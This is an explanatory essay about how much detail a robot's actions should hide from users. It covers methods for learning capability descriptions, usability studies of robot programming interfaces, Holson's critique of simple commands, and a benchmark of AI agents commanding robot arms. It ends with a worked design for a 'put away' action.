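The algorithm still has to determine which of the facts that held at the time were necessary. Suppose the vocabulary includes "cupboard open", and the cupboard was closed in every recording. A closed cupboard might be a precondition of picking up a mug, or it might be irrelevant. The algorithm looks for a test for which these two versions of the description predict different results. Here it would start the robot with the cupboard open, the mug on the table and the hand empty, and check whether the robot can end up holding the mug. If the robot can, the algorithm discards the version that requires a closed cupboard. Otherwise,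 it discards the version that doesn't.

The robot's software has no "pick up" command, because "pick up" is only a name for something the algorithm has detected. The algorithm therefore turns each test into pairs of detailed states and checks whether the software can get from the first state in each pair to the second by any means it has. Longer tests become chains of these pairs. The result describes capabilities because every test includes the software's own planning.

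Settling one fact at a time keeps the number of tests manageable. With two facts, each of which can take three forms in the preconditions and three in the effects, there are $3^4 = 81$ possible descriptions of "pick up". Two tests are enough to determine a fact's form in the preconditions, and two more are enough for its form in the effects, so eight tests can settle both facts. With ten facts, there are about 3.5 billion possible descriptions, but 40 tests would be enough.

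Verma and colleagues tried the algorithm on four simple games and found that the number of tests rose with the size of the playing grid. Software that followed a hand-written routine nearly always needed more tests than software that searched for a path, because the routine often did not pass through the states in the test. Robots with fixed routines will probably need more tests for the same reason.

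### Whether people can use the descriptions

To test whether these descriptions help, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and split them at random into two groups of 54. Both groups read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the other read plain-English descriptions of the six learned capabilities.

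Everyone answered the same five questions, each with pictures of the game at the start and end. Participants chose which of five options would lead from the first picture to the second. The options were sequences of keystrokes for the keystroke group and sequences of capabilities for the capability group. Another question contained its own answer, to check that participants were paying attention. After exclusions, the researchers analysed answers from 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group.

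The capability group answered each of the five questions significantly faster (p < 0.05) and gave more correct answers, though the researchers report no significance test for accuracy. Part of the time saved may be reading time, since one of the keystroke options was 13 keys long, but shorter instructions are one reason to offer larger actions.

A more serious limitation for a robot designer is that no group saw only the six names. People might have done just as well with "go to the key" and "open the door" as with the full lists of preconditions and effects, which take up far more room on a screen. The software also never failed at random, and every question was about how to reach a state known to be reachable. The study therefore supports describing what a robot can do in larger units, but it doesn't show whether people would notice when the robot can't do a task.

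The capability group also chose a short summary for each description from a list of eight. All 43 people chose correctly for four of the six capabilities. For "go next to the door", 9% chose "go next to the wall", and for "pick up the key", 16% chose "break the key". The second mistake may have happened because the key disappears from its cell in both cases. Similarly, "the mug is no longer on the table" is true whether the mug is in the robot's hand or on the floor, so the description of "pick up" has to include the hand.

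### Realizability and the mug against the wall

A description can be perfectly clear and still be wrong. Verma and colleagues call a capability realizable if the robot can carry it out from every detailed state that its preconditions cover:

$$\forall \tilde{s} \models \text{pre}(\tilde{c}),\quad \forall s \in f^{-1}(\tilde{s}),\quad \exists\, a_1, \dots, a_n:\quad a_n(\cdots a_1(s)\cdots) \in f^{-1}(\tilde{c}(\tilde{s}))$$

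Here $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are low-level functions, and $\tilde{c}(\tilde{s})$ is the description that should hold afterwards. Every detailed state needs a sequence, but the sequence may differ from state to state.

Suppose the home robot's "pick up" capability requires only that the mug is on the table and the hand is empty. The robot grips a mug by lowering one finger on each side and closing them. This works when the mug stands in the open, but a mug against the wall leaves no room for the second finger. The capability is not realizable, because its stated conditions can hold when the robot can't pick up the mug. An owner could check those conditions correctly, send the robot, and still see it fail.

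The designer can fix this by adding a fact to the vocabulary, such as "the mug is clear of the wall", with a test that requires at least 2 cm between them. The vocabulary then separates two situations it used to describe the same way, and "pick up" applies only when the mug is clear. A kettle beside the mug would cause the same problem, so "clear on both sides" is a better condition than one about walls, but a designer will only think of it after seeing or imagining the kettle.

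The robot's engineers could also keep the same words and improve the robot. If they teach it to slide a mug away from the wall before grasping it, the robot will have a sequence that succeeds from either position, and "the mug is on the table" becomes a sufficient condition. The owner then has one less condition to remember, but the action does more than its name suggests.

Missing conditions also distort success rates. The home robot picked up mugs in 45 of 50 tries, which looks like a robot that fails at random one time in ten. But suppose the five mugs it failed to pick up were the only ones against a wall. Then chance had nothing to do with it, and in a kitchen where half the mugs stand against the wall the robot would succeed about half the time. With the new condition in place, its record on the mugs it offers to pick up is 45 out of 45. (Even so, a 95% confidence interval would go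 down to about 92%.)

### How far the guarantees reach

Verma and colleagues prove that every capability their algorithm learns is realizable, provided the software can get from any detailed state to any other that has the same description. Without this assumption, which they call local connectivity, the proof doesn't solve the problem of the mug.

This assumption is mild in the game. The vocabulary has no word for the direction Link is facing, and he must face Ganon to defeat him, but he can turn on the spot. For the home robot, the assumption means that it can move a mug from the wall to the middle of the table. The theorem applies only to robots that can already do this, which had no problem to repair. It therefore gives designers no reason to skip testing mugs in awkward places.

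Local connectivity is also stricter than it needs to be. If the vocabulary doesn't mention what is in a mug, "mug on table" covers both full and empty mugs. The robot could pour the coffee away but not put it back, so local connectivity fails even if the robot can easily pick up either kind of mug.

The algorithm also assumes that the vocabulary can express the capability. It needs a simulator, and it learns what the simulated robot can do. If simulated fingers grip better than real ones, the descriptions will overstate the real robot's abilities. The algorithm assumes full observation, so it doesn't handle a mug hidden behind the kettle. It is guaranteed to find every capability that the vocabulary can express only as the number of recordings goes to infinity. After a finite number, the list may omit a capability that the robot has but never used in the recordings.

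The method also assumes that the software under study doesn't change, so it is poorly suited to a robot that receives updates. A later method by Srivastava and Verma starts from the old description and looks for signs of change. If a robot used to drive straight from the laboratory to the warehouse and now goes by way of the factory, it may no longer be able to take the direct route. The method then tests only the parts of the description that are in doubt. On six standard planning problems, it needed between 6.5 and 61 tests on average, compared with 15 to 316 for learning everything again.

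### Adding chance

With a real gripper, the first assumption to fail is that nothing happens by chance. The original algorithm rejects a description after one wrong prediction. Suppose the correct description of "pick up" predicts success in ten separate tests. If the robot succeeds with mugs 90% of the time at random, the correct description survives all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For glasses, with a 60% success rate, the probability is 0.6%, so the algorithm would almost certainly reject the correct description.

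Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, replace the single effect with a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Their example is a cleaning robot. If it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at the charger, then asking it to clean a room has three possible results:

- 50%: the room is clean and the battery is flat.
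- 25%: the room is clean and the robot is at the charger.
- 25%: the battery is flat and the room is still dirty.

The robot cleans the room 75% of the time, and the description also includes a battery warning for the owner. The "either... or" in the condition is also new, since Verma and colleagues allowed only sets of conditions that must all be true.

The new algorithm decides what to test by keeping two versions of each description. The pessimistic version covers only situations the algorithm has already seen. The optimistic version also covers any situation the evidence hasn't ruled out. The algorithm searches for a sequence of capabilities for which the two versions predict different outcomes, runs it 25 times, and updates both versions. When it stops, it returns the pessimistic version, which is safer in untested situations.

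Twenty-five runs are enough to expose a frequent failure but can miss a rare one. If the home robot fails at random in one of every ten attempts with mugs, there is about a 7% chance that all 25 attempts succeed and the description lists no failure.

A menu option like "put green on yellow" can look reasonable to a user even when the robot usually fails at it. Bramblett and colleagues tested a simulated version of SayCan, a robot arm that uses a language model to choose among its skills, with four blocks and a cup. It put the green block on the yellow one in only about 6% of attempts. In 40% it picked up the whole tower instead, and when the two blocks were close together, its object detector often mistook yellow for green. The language model was a small one from 2024, so the 6% doesn't show how well current robots would do.

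The other finding matters more for designers. Bramblett and colleagues first tried to generalise over objects and places, as Verma and colleagues do, but the resulting descriptions predicted poorly. A language-model agent in a small grid world could fetch a key from some parts of the grid but not from others that were connected in the same way. It succeeded 80% of the time from one corner but failed when it started near the key. The home robot has a milder version of this problem, because a single entry for "pick up an object" would combine its 90% success rate for mugs with its 60% rate for glasses. Mugs and glasses need separate descriptions, or at least separate probabilities.

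The newer method still needs a simulator, full observation and a vocabulary supplied in advance.

### Starting from the robot's skills

Many robots do come with a list of skills, like the five in FEIJOA. Their designers know what the robot's actions are but lack the words to describe when they work. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) summarises his earlier finding with Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez that a robot's skills determine which symbols its planner needs, and that adding a skill requires a new set of symbols.

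Symbols learned from the robot's skills avoid the problem of the mug against the wall. If software learns a symbol for the states in which the grasp succeeds, that symbol is false for such a mug from the start. But it may not correspond to any word, and Verma and colleagues point out that people could only attach a meaning to such symbols afterwards. Everyone understands a phrase from the user's own vocabulary, such as "on the table", but it poorly matches what the gripper can do.

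Other methods differ in what the robot starts with. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts with known symbols and learns the skills from demonstrations. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both the symbols and the skills at once from demonstrations. Neither method is designed to explain to an owner what a finished robot can do.

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) come closer to that with *SkillWrapper*, a system that starts with a robot's skills and no vocabulary, and produces conditions that people can read. They tested it in simulation and on real robots. Suppose, as in the mug example, that "pick up" works on one mug and fails on another, but the current description predicts success for both. To add a condition, the system gives the two cases to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can interpret images, which proposes a fact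 that tells them apart, such as "the mug is clear of the wall". The system keeps the proposal only if it scores well enough when checked against every attempt so far. Later, the foundation model judges from camera images whether the fact holds.

A second rule covers effects: if a successful attempt and a failed one produce the same changes in the current vocabulary, the system searches for a fact that distinguishes them. This would separate a successful attempt from one that drops the mug on the floor, since the mug leaves the table in both cases. Both rules depend on failed attempts, so the system can choose practice sequences in which it predicts that about half the attempts will fail. This is reasonable with plastic mugs in a laboratory but would be expensive with glasses, which can break.

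SkillWrapper's descriptions cannot represent chance. If a glass slips in two of five identical attempts, no difference between the attempts explains the slips, although checking each of the foundation model's proposals against all the attempts should remove many false explanations. The system also assumes that the robot can tell whether an attempt succeeded. A language model marked many of the replayed failures from Spot as done, which suggests that this is hard. Finally, the foundation model's wording is readable, but a designer still has to find out whether the owner would call the same mug "clear of the wall".

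## How much detail an action should hide

A designer has to decide how much of a task each action should cover. The home robot's menu could offer "close the gripper", "pick up the mug", "put the mug away" or "clear the table". With "put the mug away", the owner makes one choice instead of several and doesn't have to think about grippers. But if the mug is still on the table afterwards, the owner can't tell whether the robot missed the mug, lost its grip or found the cupboard full, and can't repeat only the part that failed.

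A larger action also makes decisions for the owner, such as whether to retry a failed grasp. The robot picks up a glass in 60% of tries. Suppose that once it holds a glass, it gets it into the cupboard 95% of the time. "Put the glass away" then succeeds in $0.6 \times 0.95$, or 57% of cases. If the software retries a failed grasp once, and the tries are independent, the chance of a successful grasp rises to 84%, and the whole action succeeds in $0.84 \times 0.95$, or about 80% of cases. But the first try may have cracked the glass, and an owner who had to select "pick up" again would probably have looked at it first.

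### Closeness of mapping, viscosity and hidden dependencies

Thomas Green and Alan Blackwell developed the Cognitive Dimensions, a vocabulary for discussing such trade-offs. Their 1998 tutorial, *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts*, applies it to anything people use to store or change information, from spreadsheets to car radios. Three of the roughly 13 dimensions matter most for robot actions.

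Closeness of mapping is how closely the commands correspond to what the user wants to achieve. A closer mapping narrows the gulf of execution.

Viscosity is how much work it takes to make one change. Suppose an owner has taught the robot to clear four mugs from a table by recording six arm positions for each mug. If the table moves, the owner has to record all 24 positions again. Green and Blackwell call this repetition viscosity. A "pick up" action that finds the mug by camera avoids this repetition because it has no recorded positions to replace. Green and Blackwell also describe knock-on viscosity, in which one change forces others, as when moving one class in a school timetable displaces several more.

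A hidden dependency is a link between two things that isn't fully visible to the user. In a spreadsheet, a cell doesn't show which other cells use its value. On the home robot, "clear the table" might run "put away", which might look up a stored choice of cupboard. Someone who changes the cupboard for one glass could later find that every glass goes there.

Larger actions tend to reduce viscosity and add hidden dependencies. Blackwell and Green (2002), in *Notational Systems*, describe a central-heating controller with separate settings for each day of the week. Entering the same times for every weekday is tedious, so one manufacturer added a button that copies a day's settings to the next day. This made the controller much harder to explain, and users couldn't easily check what the button had done.

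Blackwell and Green argue that no dimension is good or bad in itself, because its effect depends on what the user is doing. Viscosity, or resistance to change, hardly affects an owner who runs the same routine every evening, but an owner who is still working out the routine will notice it constantly. In a safety-critical system, some viscosity may be desirable because it keeps a small slip from doing great damage.

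### One speaking command, then four

Diprose and colleagues used this vocabulary to test their programming interfaces for social robots. Their first interface, for the Nao robot, centred on the command "say_to", which took a text and an audience. The robot made eye contact with a listener and then spoke. If there were several listeners, it chose one at random and turned to another at random for each new sentence. Tags in the text made it wave or point while it said particular words.

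Nine people took part in the test. One withdrew for lack of programming experience, and the others had programmed for three to ten years, though most had never programmed a robot. They played a quiz that the robot hosted, read the documentation, and spent 30 to 40 minutes turning a greeting program into a number-guessing game. They then answered a questionnaire based on the Cognitive Dimensions.

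Participants made 49 positive general comments and 3 negative ones. Their comments about particular features were almost evenly split, with 51 positive and 53 negative, but 31 of the negative ones concerned the method for putting commands in order. Participants liked how closely "say_to" matched what they wanted the robot to do. Speech recognition, however, was too low-level. They found it tedious because it took so much code, and one suggested replacing it with a single command such as "listen".

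The researchers later learned the limits of "say_to" by interviewing members of Hanson Robotics, which makes robots with human-like faces, and the OpenCog Foundation. These developers needed robots to gesture or change expression while silent, and to make several gestures at once. "Say_to" could do neither because it produced gestures only to accompany speech. The developers also wanted to store actions and reuse them. The eight programmers who used the interface had not run into these limits because a guessing game requires a robot to do little besides talk.

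For the second interface, Diprose and colleagues split "say_to" into four commands: say, gaze, gesture and expression. They added ways to wait for an action, stop it, and run several actions together or in sequence. Many settings had default values, so a programmer could make the robot wave by naming only the gesture, or could also specify whom to wave at and for how long.

Four software engineering students used this version for two weeks. They built a program that let someone in the room with a Nao chat with someone elsewhere. The robot sent what it heard as text messages and read the replies aloud, raising its hand whenever it came to a question mark. Even with the command split, the students found the interface easy to understand and considered it high-level. One said that it suited programmers with no experience of robots.

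The interface had not solved the problem of hidden failures either. When a program went wrong, the students could see that an action had not started or had already finished, but not what had happened in between. Error messages were little help, so they had to study the lower-level software that the interface was supposed to spare them. They also couldn't change an action, such as its speed, once it had begun, and they wanted to pause the robot's speech and adjust its volume.

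Diprose and colleagues conclude that commands such as "say" and "gaze" are at a more suitable level than "say_to". Their evidence is fairly weak, because the two rounds had different participants, tasks and durations, and nobody did the same task with both interfaces. All the participants could program. The developers' complaints about missing abilities are still convincing, because whether an interface lacks an ability doesn't depend on the sample size. Diprose and colleagues suggest that their findings might extend to robots that move around or handle objects, but they did not test this.

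### Four ways to tell an arm to move a block

A group led from Johns Hopkins University made a more direct comparison with CoSTAR, a system for instructing industrial robot arms. Its users assemble a plan on screen as a tree of steps and can move the arm by hand to show it a position. Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans*, gave different people the same tasks with four different sets of actions:

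- Simple: the arm moves to recorded positions and opens or closes its gripper. It has no information about the objects around it.
- Motion Planning: the arm also detects objects and plans paths around them, but the user still records fixed positions.
- Relative Motion: the user records positions relative to a detected object, so that they move with it.
- SmartMove: the user demonstrates a grasp, then specifies a type of object and a region, such as any block on the robot's right.

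SmartMove hides the most work. Its grasping action lists the objects that match the user's description and uses each object's symmetry to work out several possible grips. It sorts the grips by how far the joints would have to move and plans paths to them in that order. The arm then lines up with the object, moves in, closes the gripper and lifts.

The analysis covers 35 people, mostly students of computer science, engineering and related subjects. After 15 minutes of training, they had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks. Task A was to move two blocks from right to left without knocking over an obstacle. Task B was the same, but with one block in a new place and the obstacle closer. In task C, all the blocks were in new places, and the arm also had to set the former obstacle on top of one of them.

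Participants earned points for each object moved and up to two more per task for speed, and lost a point for knocking over the obstacle in task A or B. They also filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored out of 100.

| Actions | Users | Average time, task A | Completed task B | Average time, task B | Total score | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9 | 8:39 | 67% | 7:06 | 7.15 | 73.8 |
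| Motion Planning | 9 | 11:43 | 89% | 9:36 | 6.58 | 74.2 |
| Relative Motion | 8 | 12:24 | 63% | 9:16 | 5.56 | 69.5 |
| SmartMove | 9 | 10:23 | 100% | 5:40 | 8.31 | 75.3 |

SmartMove was slower than Simple on the first task and faster on the second. The average times for the two tasks add up to 16:03 for SmartMove and 15:45 for Simple, so by the end of task B, SmartMove users had nearly made up the extra time they spent learning it. They gained on the second task because SmartMove plans were less viscous, meaning easier to change. When a block moved, SmartMove users could reuse most of their plan, while Simple users had to replace recorded positions, which one participant called "a little inconvenient" to do one by one.

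After the participants had left, the researchers ran some of their plans in altered scenes. With extra obstacles, SmartMove plans averaged 1.65 points and Motion Planning plans 0.43. With the objects moved, SmartMove plans averaged 2.25 and Relative Motion plans 1.5. Simple plans could not adapt.

SmartMove's lead over the two intermediate sets of actions is fairly solid, since the differences in task B and in the total score remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its lead over Simple is less certain. The difference in task B just misses the corrected threshold (p = 0.021 against 0.017), and the researchers report no test for the total. The results in altered scenes miss that threshold too. The researchers excluded two people because the perception system malfunctioned during their sessions, which is reasonable in a study of interfaces but biases the results in favor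 of any action that depends on a camera.

### Why perception helped so little

Users scored lower with Motion Planning and Relative Motion than with Simple, even though the robot had more information. Paxton and colleagues attribute this to the users' mental models. People with the Simple actions found the robot predictable, if laborious, because it went exactly where they had put it. People with the two intermediate sets often couldn't predict what the robot would do or explain its behavior afterwards, and one reported that it "spazzed out".

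An earlier pilot with five people shows how such surprises came about. In *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots*, Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues (2017) describe how the software numbered the objects it detected and could give the same block a different number in the next scan. A user who had recorded a position relative to "block 2" might reasonably assume that this meant the block on the left, but after another scan the arm could go to a different block. Another surprise was that the motion planner treated every object as an obstacle, including the one the user wanted to grasp, so the arm could not approach a block until the user switched off collision checking for it.

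Both behaviours make sense to a roboticist, but they are hidden dependencies for everyone else, because a recorded position depends on a numbering scheme and a grasp depends on a safety setting elsewhere in the plan. With the intermediate actions, users had to manage the robot's concepts and still do the work those concepts were for.

SmartMove removed both problems. A user asks for a type of object in a region, so the numbers no longer matter, and the software handles collisions during the grasp. It was also the most complicated of the four to set up. The one pilot participant who used it cut their time from 11:00 on the first task to 3:08 on the second, but called the procedure for adding a SmartMove needlessly complex and had little confidence in the result. Hiding more detail does not necessarily reduce the number of questions a user must answer. SmartMove required more answers than "move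 to position 4", but the questions were about blocks and sides of the table, which the user could answer.

Some confusion remained in the larger study. Users often thought they had to demonstrate a new grasp for each block, which was unnecessary. They didn't realise that they did have to teach a new position for each block they put down. Grasping and releasing looked like a matching pair, so it was natural to expect them to generalise in the same way. One user said they couldn't work out why the robot had chosen the next block but could see that it worked. Not understanding the robot's choice is harmless when the blocks are identical, but an owner may care which mug the robot takes.

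### Holson's objection to "grasp_object"

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who worked on Everyday Robots at Google X, thinks simple actions of this kind usually fail. In *The Mythical Non-Roboticist*, he describes spending months on a framework meant to let non-roboticists program robots before deciding the idea was a mistake. He then watched other groups make the same mistake.

Holson gives two reasons why robot programming is hard. The first is incidental complexity, such as awkward drivers, unreliable wifi, and error messages that refer to something deep in the software. Better tools can remove this. The second is intrinsic to the job. Robots sense and act on the world imperfectly, and a method that works often suits only one task, one robot and one environment. Holson argues that a simple command can't remove this intrinsic complexity, because a command simple enough to look attractive has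 too few settings to cover what varies in the world.

Holson's example is "grasp_object". It looks good in a demonstration but lasts about 15 minutes in real work, because three or four of the assumptions built into "grasp" and "object" are wrong for the job. Holson doesn't list them, but in a kitchen the designers might have assumed that the object is rigid, that a firm grip won't damage it, that it can tilt as it is lifted, and that nothing is resting on it. A tea towel breaks the first assumption, a paper cup the second, a full mug of coffee the third, and the bottom bowl of a stack the fourth. According to Holson, designers then resist adding settings because they want to keep the command tidy, and users have to invent workarounds that are more complicated than the settings would have been.

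Holson's essay seems to be about product design, as Hackaday's *Programming Robots Is Hard* (2024) suggests, and he doesn't conclude that only specialists should program robots. He recommends designing for people who are as clever as the designer but have less patience for pointless difficulty, and being able to name three real people who will use the result. He wants commands with "maximum flexibility but good defaults". For example, "Pick up the mug" should work as it stands, but someone with a full mug should be able to add that it must stay level.

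Synthiam, a company that sells robot-programming software, published a reply called *Demystifying Robot Programming*. It argues that robots can be made easier to use without limiting what they can do, and compares robotics with desktop publishing and web development, which simple tools opened to the public. Synthiam has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The comparison is also weak on the most important point, because a robot's actions can fail in ways that page layout doesn't, such as when a glass slips from its grip.

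Holson offers experience rather than data, so the experiments are a useful check on his account. The history of "say_to" fits it well. Everyone liked the command in a short trial, but developers with real products later found that it was built on a wrong assumption, that a robot gestures only when it speaks. Diprose and colleagues' remedy, smaller commands with optional settings, is close to Holson's. Unlike him, they caution that every default is also a hidden dependency, because a programmer who reads "wave" can't see how long the wave will last.

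CoSTAR looks like a counterexample because people using its highest-level action, SmartMove, did best, but the task was narrow. The arm handled two kinds of object on one table. Its software already recognised both, and SmartMove's assumptions about grasping were true of both. Holson makes an exception for traditional manufacturing cells, where working solutions already exist and the obstacle is the cost of setting them up. CoSTAR's tasks resembled that kind of work. SmartMove also let users set the object type, the region and the distance from which the arm approaches, so it hid less detail than "grasp_object".

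Simple actions work where their assumptions hold, and a designer can find out where that is by listing the assumptions and checking them against the objects the robot will handle. "Pick up" may be safe for someone who owns six identical mugs, but if it has to work for "anything on the kitchen table", Holson is probably right.

His remedy works better for programmers than for owners of home robots. An optional grip-force setting is useful only to someone who knows that grip force was the problem, and an owner who sees a crushed paper cup may blame the camera instead.

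### Showing users how the robot works

One response is to teach users more about the robot's inner workings. In *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between keeping an interface simple and showing how the robot really works. They chose to favour showing how it works, although they expected this to make users less satisfied. They still left out the lowest levels, so their display showed, for example, whether the robot could see a person but not the coordinates from its person detector.

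An online study tested the idea with 81 people and a simulated robot that had to learn three areas of a flat. For each area, the user had to stand where the robot could see them, tell it to follow, lead it there, and tell it they had arrived. About half the participants first programmed this sequence by filling in forms with a tutorial, and the rest watched a video about it. Independently of that, about half saw a live display of what the robot was sensing and which behaviour it had selected.

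People learned more about how the robot worked by programming the sequence, but they rated the system as less usable and were no more successful. Of those who programmed it, 60% taught the robot all three areas within the 30-minute limit, compared with 81% of those who only had the live display and 65% of those who had neither. With about 20 people in each group, the 16-point gap between the two groups that didn't program could easily be chance. Some people in the programming groups spent so long on the forms, or got so stuck in them, that they never taught the robot any areas.

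Hindemith and colleagues also found that people who succeeded knew more about the robot, particularly about what triggers a behaviour and how the robot chooses between behaviours. They take this as evidence that knowledge improves the interaction, but success may have produced some of the knowledge. Participants took the knowledge test after the session, and those who succeeded had seen more of the robot's behaviours run from start to finish.

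The failures suggest a simpler approach than teaching users the architecture. Many people treated the text box as a chatbot and typed commands the robot couldn't use. Others got the robot to follow them to the right place but never told it that they had arrived. A line on the screen reading "waiting for you to say we have arrived" would have solved the second problem without any forms. An action can hide its joint angles and still show which condition it is waiting for, so that the user can act on it.

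### What AI agents can show about action levels

Holson thinks the intrinsic difficulty will always remain, though he allowed that effective general-purpose AI might change his mind. General-purpose models now operate robots through lists of commands, and *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) tests which lists work best for them. It gave AI agents 30 simulated tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance, and inserting a graphics card. The cameras, motor control and scoring stayed the same, and only the available actions changed.

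Twelve interfaces combined six kinds of action with two ways of giving commands. Depending on the interface, an agent could set joint angles, shift the gripper by a chosen amount, move it in fixed steps, send it to an exact position, point to a place in the camera image, or call a named skill such as "pick" or "place". For each kind of action, the agent either gave one command at a time or wrote a short program that ran several. A thirteenth interface offered all of these options and let the agent choose.

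Changing only the interface moved the success rate of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, from 45% to 81%. When agents gave one command at a time, named skills needed the fewest decisions, with a median of 19 exchanges for Claude Code against 28 to 37 for the other kinds of action, but they did not give the highest success rate. Claude Code succeeded most often with programs that shifted the gripper by chosen amounts. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did best when it could choose freely among all the actions.

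The ranking changed on a real arm. Bai and colleagues ran five of the tasks there, with 50 runs per agent for each kind of action:

| Kind of action | Claude Code, simulated | Claude Code, real | Codex, simulated | Codex, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named skills | 90% | 36% | 90% | 52% |
| Shifting the gripper | 70% | 54% | 60% | 66% |

Grasps slipped on the real arm, and its two cameras sometimes gave positions for the same object that differed by as much as 1.5 cm. Agents that succeeded often put an object down, looked at the result and nudged the object into place. Small movements made this easy, while a named skill ran its built-in routine to the end. With 50 runs each, the gaps of 14 and 18 points could be partly luck, but both agents show the same reversal.

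When both agents could freely choose actions at any level of detail, they completed all five tasks in simulation but only 44% of runs on the real arm. This is some evidence that flexibility alone is not a remedy, although the free-choice interface lacked the good defaults that Holson asks for.

The users in this benchmark were all AI agents, which differ from people in ways that matter. An agent will work through 35 rounds of joint angles without getting bored or giving up. It sees the table through cameras, while an owner standing in the kitchen can look directly. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a command matches what a user expects, which was the main difficulty in the CoSTAR studies. Writing programs raised Claude Code's average success by 11 points and Codex's by less than 3. Since even the two agents differed, there is little reason to expect people to share either agent's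 preferences.

The results are better evidence about the robot. A packaged skill that fails because the gripper is a centimetre off will fail no matter who selected it, but someone who can make a small correction may be able to rescue it. A designer can therefore use AI agents to find out with little effort where an action needs to be adjustable, and then ask people whether they understand the adjustment. The benchmark also applies directly to a robot whose owner speaks to an AI agent that commands the arm. The owner and the agent can then work at different levels of detail, with the owner saying "put the mug away" and the agent choosing the gripper movements.

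### A procedure for choosing a level

Blackwell and Green suggest deciding what the user will be doing, choosing some representative tasks, and going through each one step by step, asking how the user would correct a mistake or change their mind. For a robot's actions, that procedure can be made more specific:

1. Name three real people who will use the robot, and write down what they would ask it to do. Include changes, such as a new cupboard or a visitor's oversized mug.
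2. Start with the largest action that these people already have a name for. For the mug, this is probably "put away".
3. List what the action assumes. Hide an assumption that is true in all of their homes. If it varies and the robot can sense it, leave it to the software. If it varies and only the user knows, make it a setting with a default. If neither can supply it, add a precondition that rules the case out, so that the action remains realizable, meaning that the robot can carry it out whenever its stated conditions hold.
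4. Split the action wherever somebody needs only part of it. An owner who wants the robot to hold a mug out for filling needs "pick up" without "place". "Put away" can stay on the menu as a combination of the two.
5. Have people do a task and then a changed version of it, because a single task conceals viscosity. Before each run, ask them what the robot will do.
6. Make the action fail on purpose, with a full cupboard or a mug out of reach, and ask people what went wrong. If they can't tell, improve the message before splitting the action. The students who used the four smaller speaking commands still couldn't see why their programs failed.
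7. Measure success on the real robot, with and without a chance for the user to step in partway.

How much detail an action should hide may differ between objects. The home robot succeeds in picking up mugs nine times in ten, and a dropped mug often survives, so "put away" can run without stopping. With glasses, the robot could stop after each failed grasp and let the owner check the glass before it tries again. The owner would still select "put away" for both.

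## Naming actions and choosing their parameters

An action named "put away" lets the software choose where an object goes. An owner who wants a mug in the dishwasher today and on a shelf tomorrow needs an action with a parameter for the destination, such as "put [object] in [place]", where the owner fills in the brackets. The action also depends on parameters that this command leaves out, such as how fast the arm moves, how hard the fingers squeeze and what path the arm takes around obstacles. The designer has to decide who sets each parameter.

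### Who sets what

For the home robot, a reasonable division looks like this:

| Quantity | Who sets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The user, every time | Only the user knows which mug they want moved |
| Place | The user, every time | After a wrong guess, the user has to hunt for the mug |
| Speed | "Normal", unless the user picks "slow" | One speed suits most people, but there may be a toddler in the kitchen |
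| Gentleness | "Normal", unless the user picks "gentle" | The robot can't tell an heirloom from a cheap tumbler |
| Grip force | The robot | It depends on weight, friction and acceleration |
| Path | The robot | It depends on obstacles and joint limits |

Speed and gentleness have defaults because the owner usually doesn't care about them. When the owner does care, the reason is often something the robot can't sense. The choices are words because few people know whether 0.3 metres per second is fast for a robot arm.

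A careful owner might also like to control the grip force, but has no good way to choose a value. Two fingers hold a glass by friction. If each finger presses with force $N$, the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, and the arm accelerates upwards at $a$, a glass of mass $m$ stays in the grip only if

$$N \ge \frac{m(g+a)}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a 0.3 kg glass and an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the glass is dry and $\mu$ is 0.4, each finger must press with at least 4.4 newtons. If the glass is wet and the friction is half as strong, the minimum doubles to 8.9 newtons. An owner who turned the force down to 5 newtons to protect the glass would be fine on most days and would drop it straight after washing up.

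In this design, "gentle" makes the arm accelerate more slowly and lower the object more carefully onto the shelf. It can't simply mean a looser grip, but at 0.5 m/s² the wet glass needs only 7.7 newtons, so the robot can squeeze a little less and still hold it. "Slow" limits the arm's top speed, for the sake of people nearby. Owners may not see the difference between the two settings, and if a trial shows that they don't, the designer should merge them.

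### The action written out

In words that an owner could read on a screen, the action might be:

- **You choose:** an object and a place.
- **You can change:** speed (normal or slow) and handling (normal or gentle).
- **Before the robot starts:** its hand is empty, and it can see the object. The object is clear on both sides, is less than 8 cm wide where the fingers close, and weighs no more than 1 kg. The place is open and has a free spot within reach.
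- **Afterwards:** the object is standing in the place you chose, the hand is empty, and everything else is where it was.
- **If the robot refuses:** "The vase is 11 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm. The robot has not touched the vase."
- **If the robot tries and fails:** "The glass slipped as the robot lifted it. It is on its side on the table. Check it for cracks before you try again."

The robot can check the width with its camera before the arm moves. Weight is harder to check, because a jug looks much the same empty or full. If the software has no weight on record, the robot has to lift the object a centimetre, weigh it, and put it back down if it is over 1 kg. The robot should then report in its message that it lifted the jug and put it back, since the owner may want to check for spills.

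The refusal and failure messages differ because a refusal leaves the kitchen as it was and a failed attempt may not. Both messages give a reason, which many systems have not done. *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations*, by Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a two-armed robot from 2014 that answered "Cannot execute action" both when it couldn't find an object and when its arm couldn't reach. A user could solve the first problem by putting the missing object on the table and the second by moving things closer, but couldn't tell from the message which to try.

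### Settings that users don't notice

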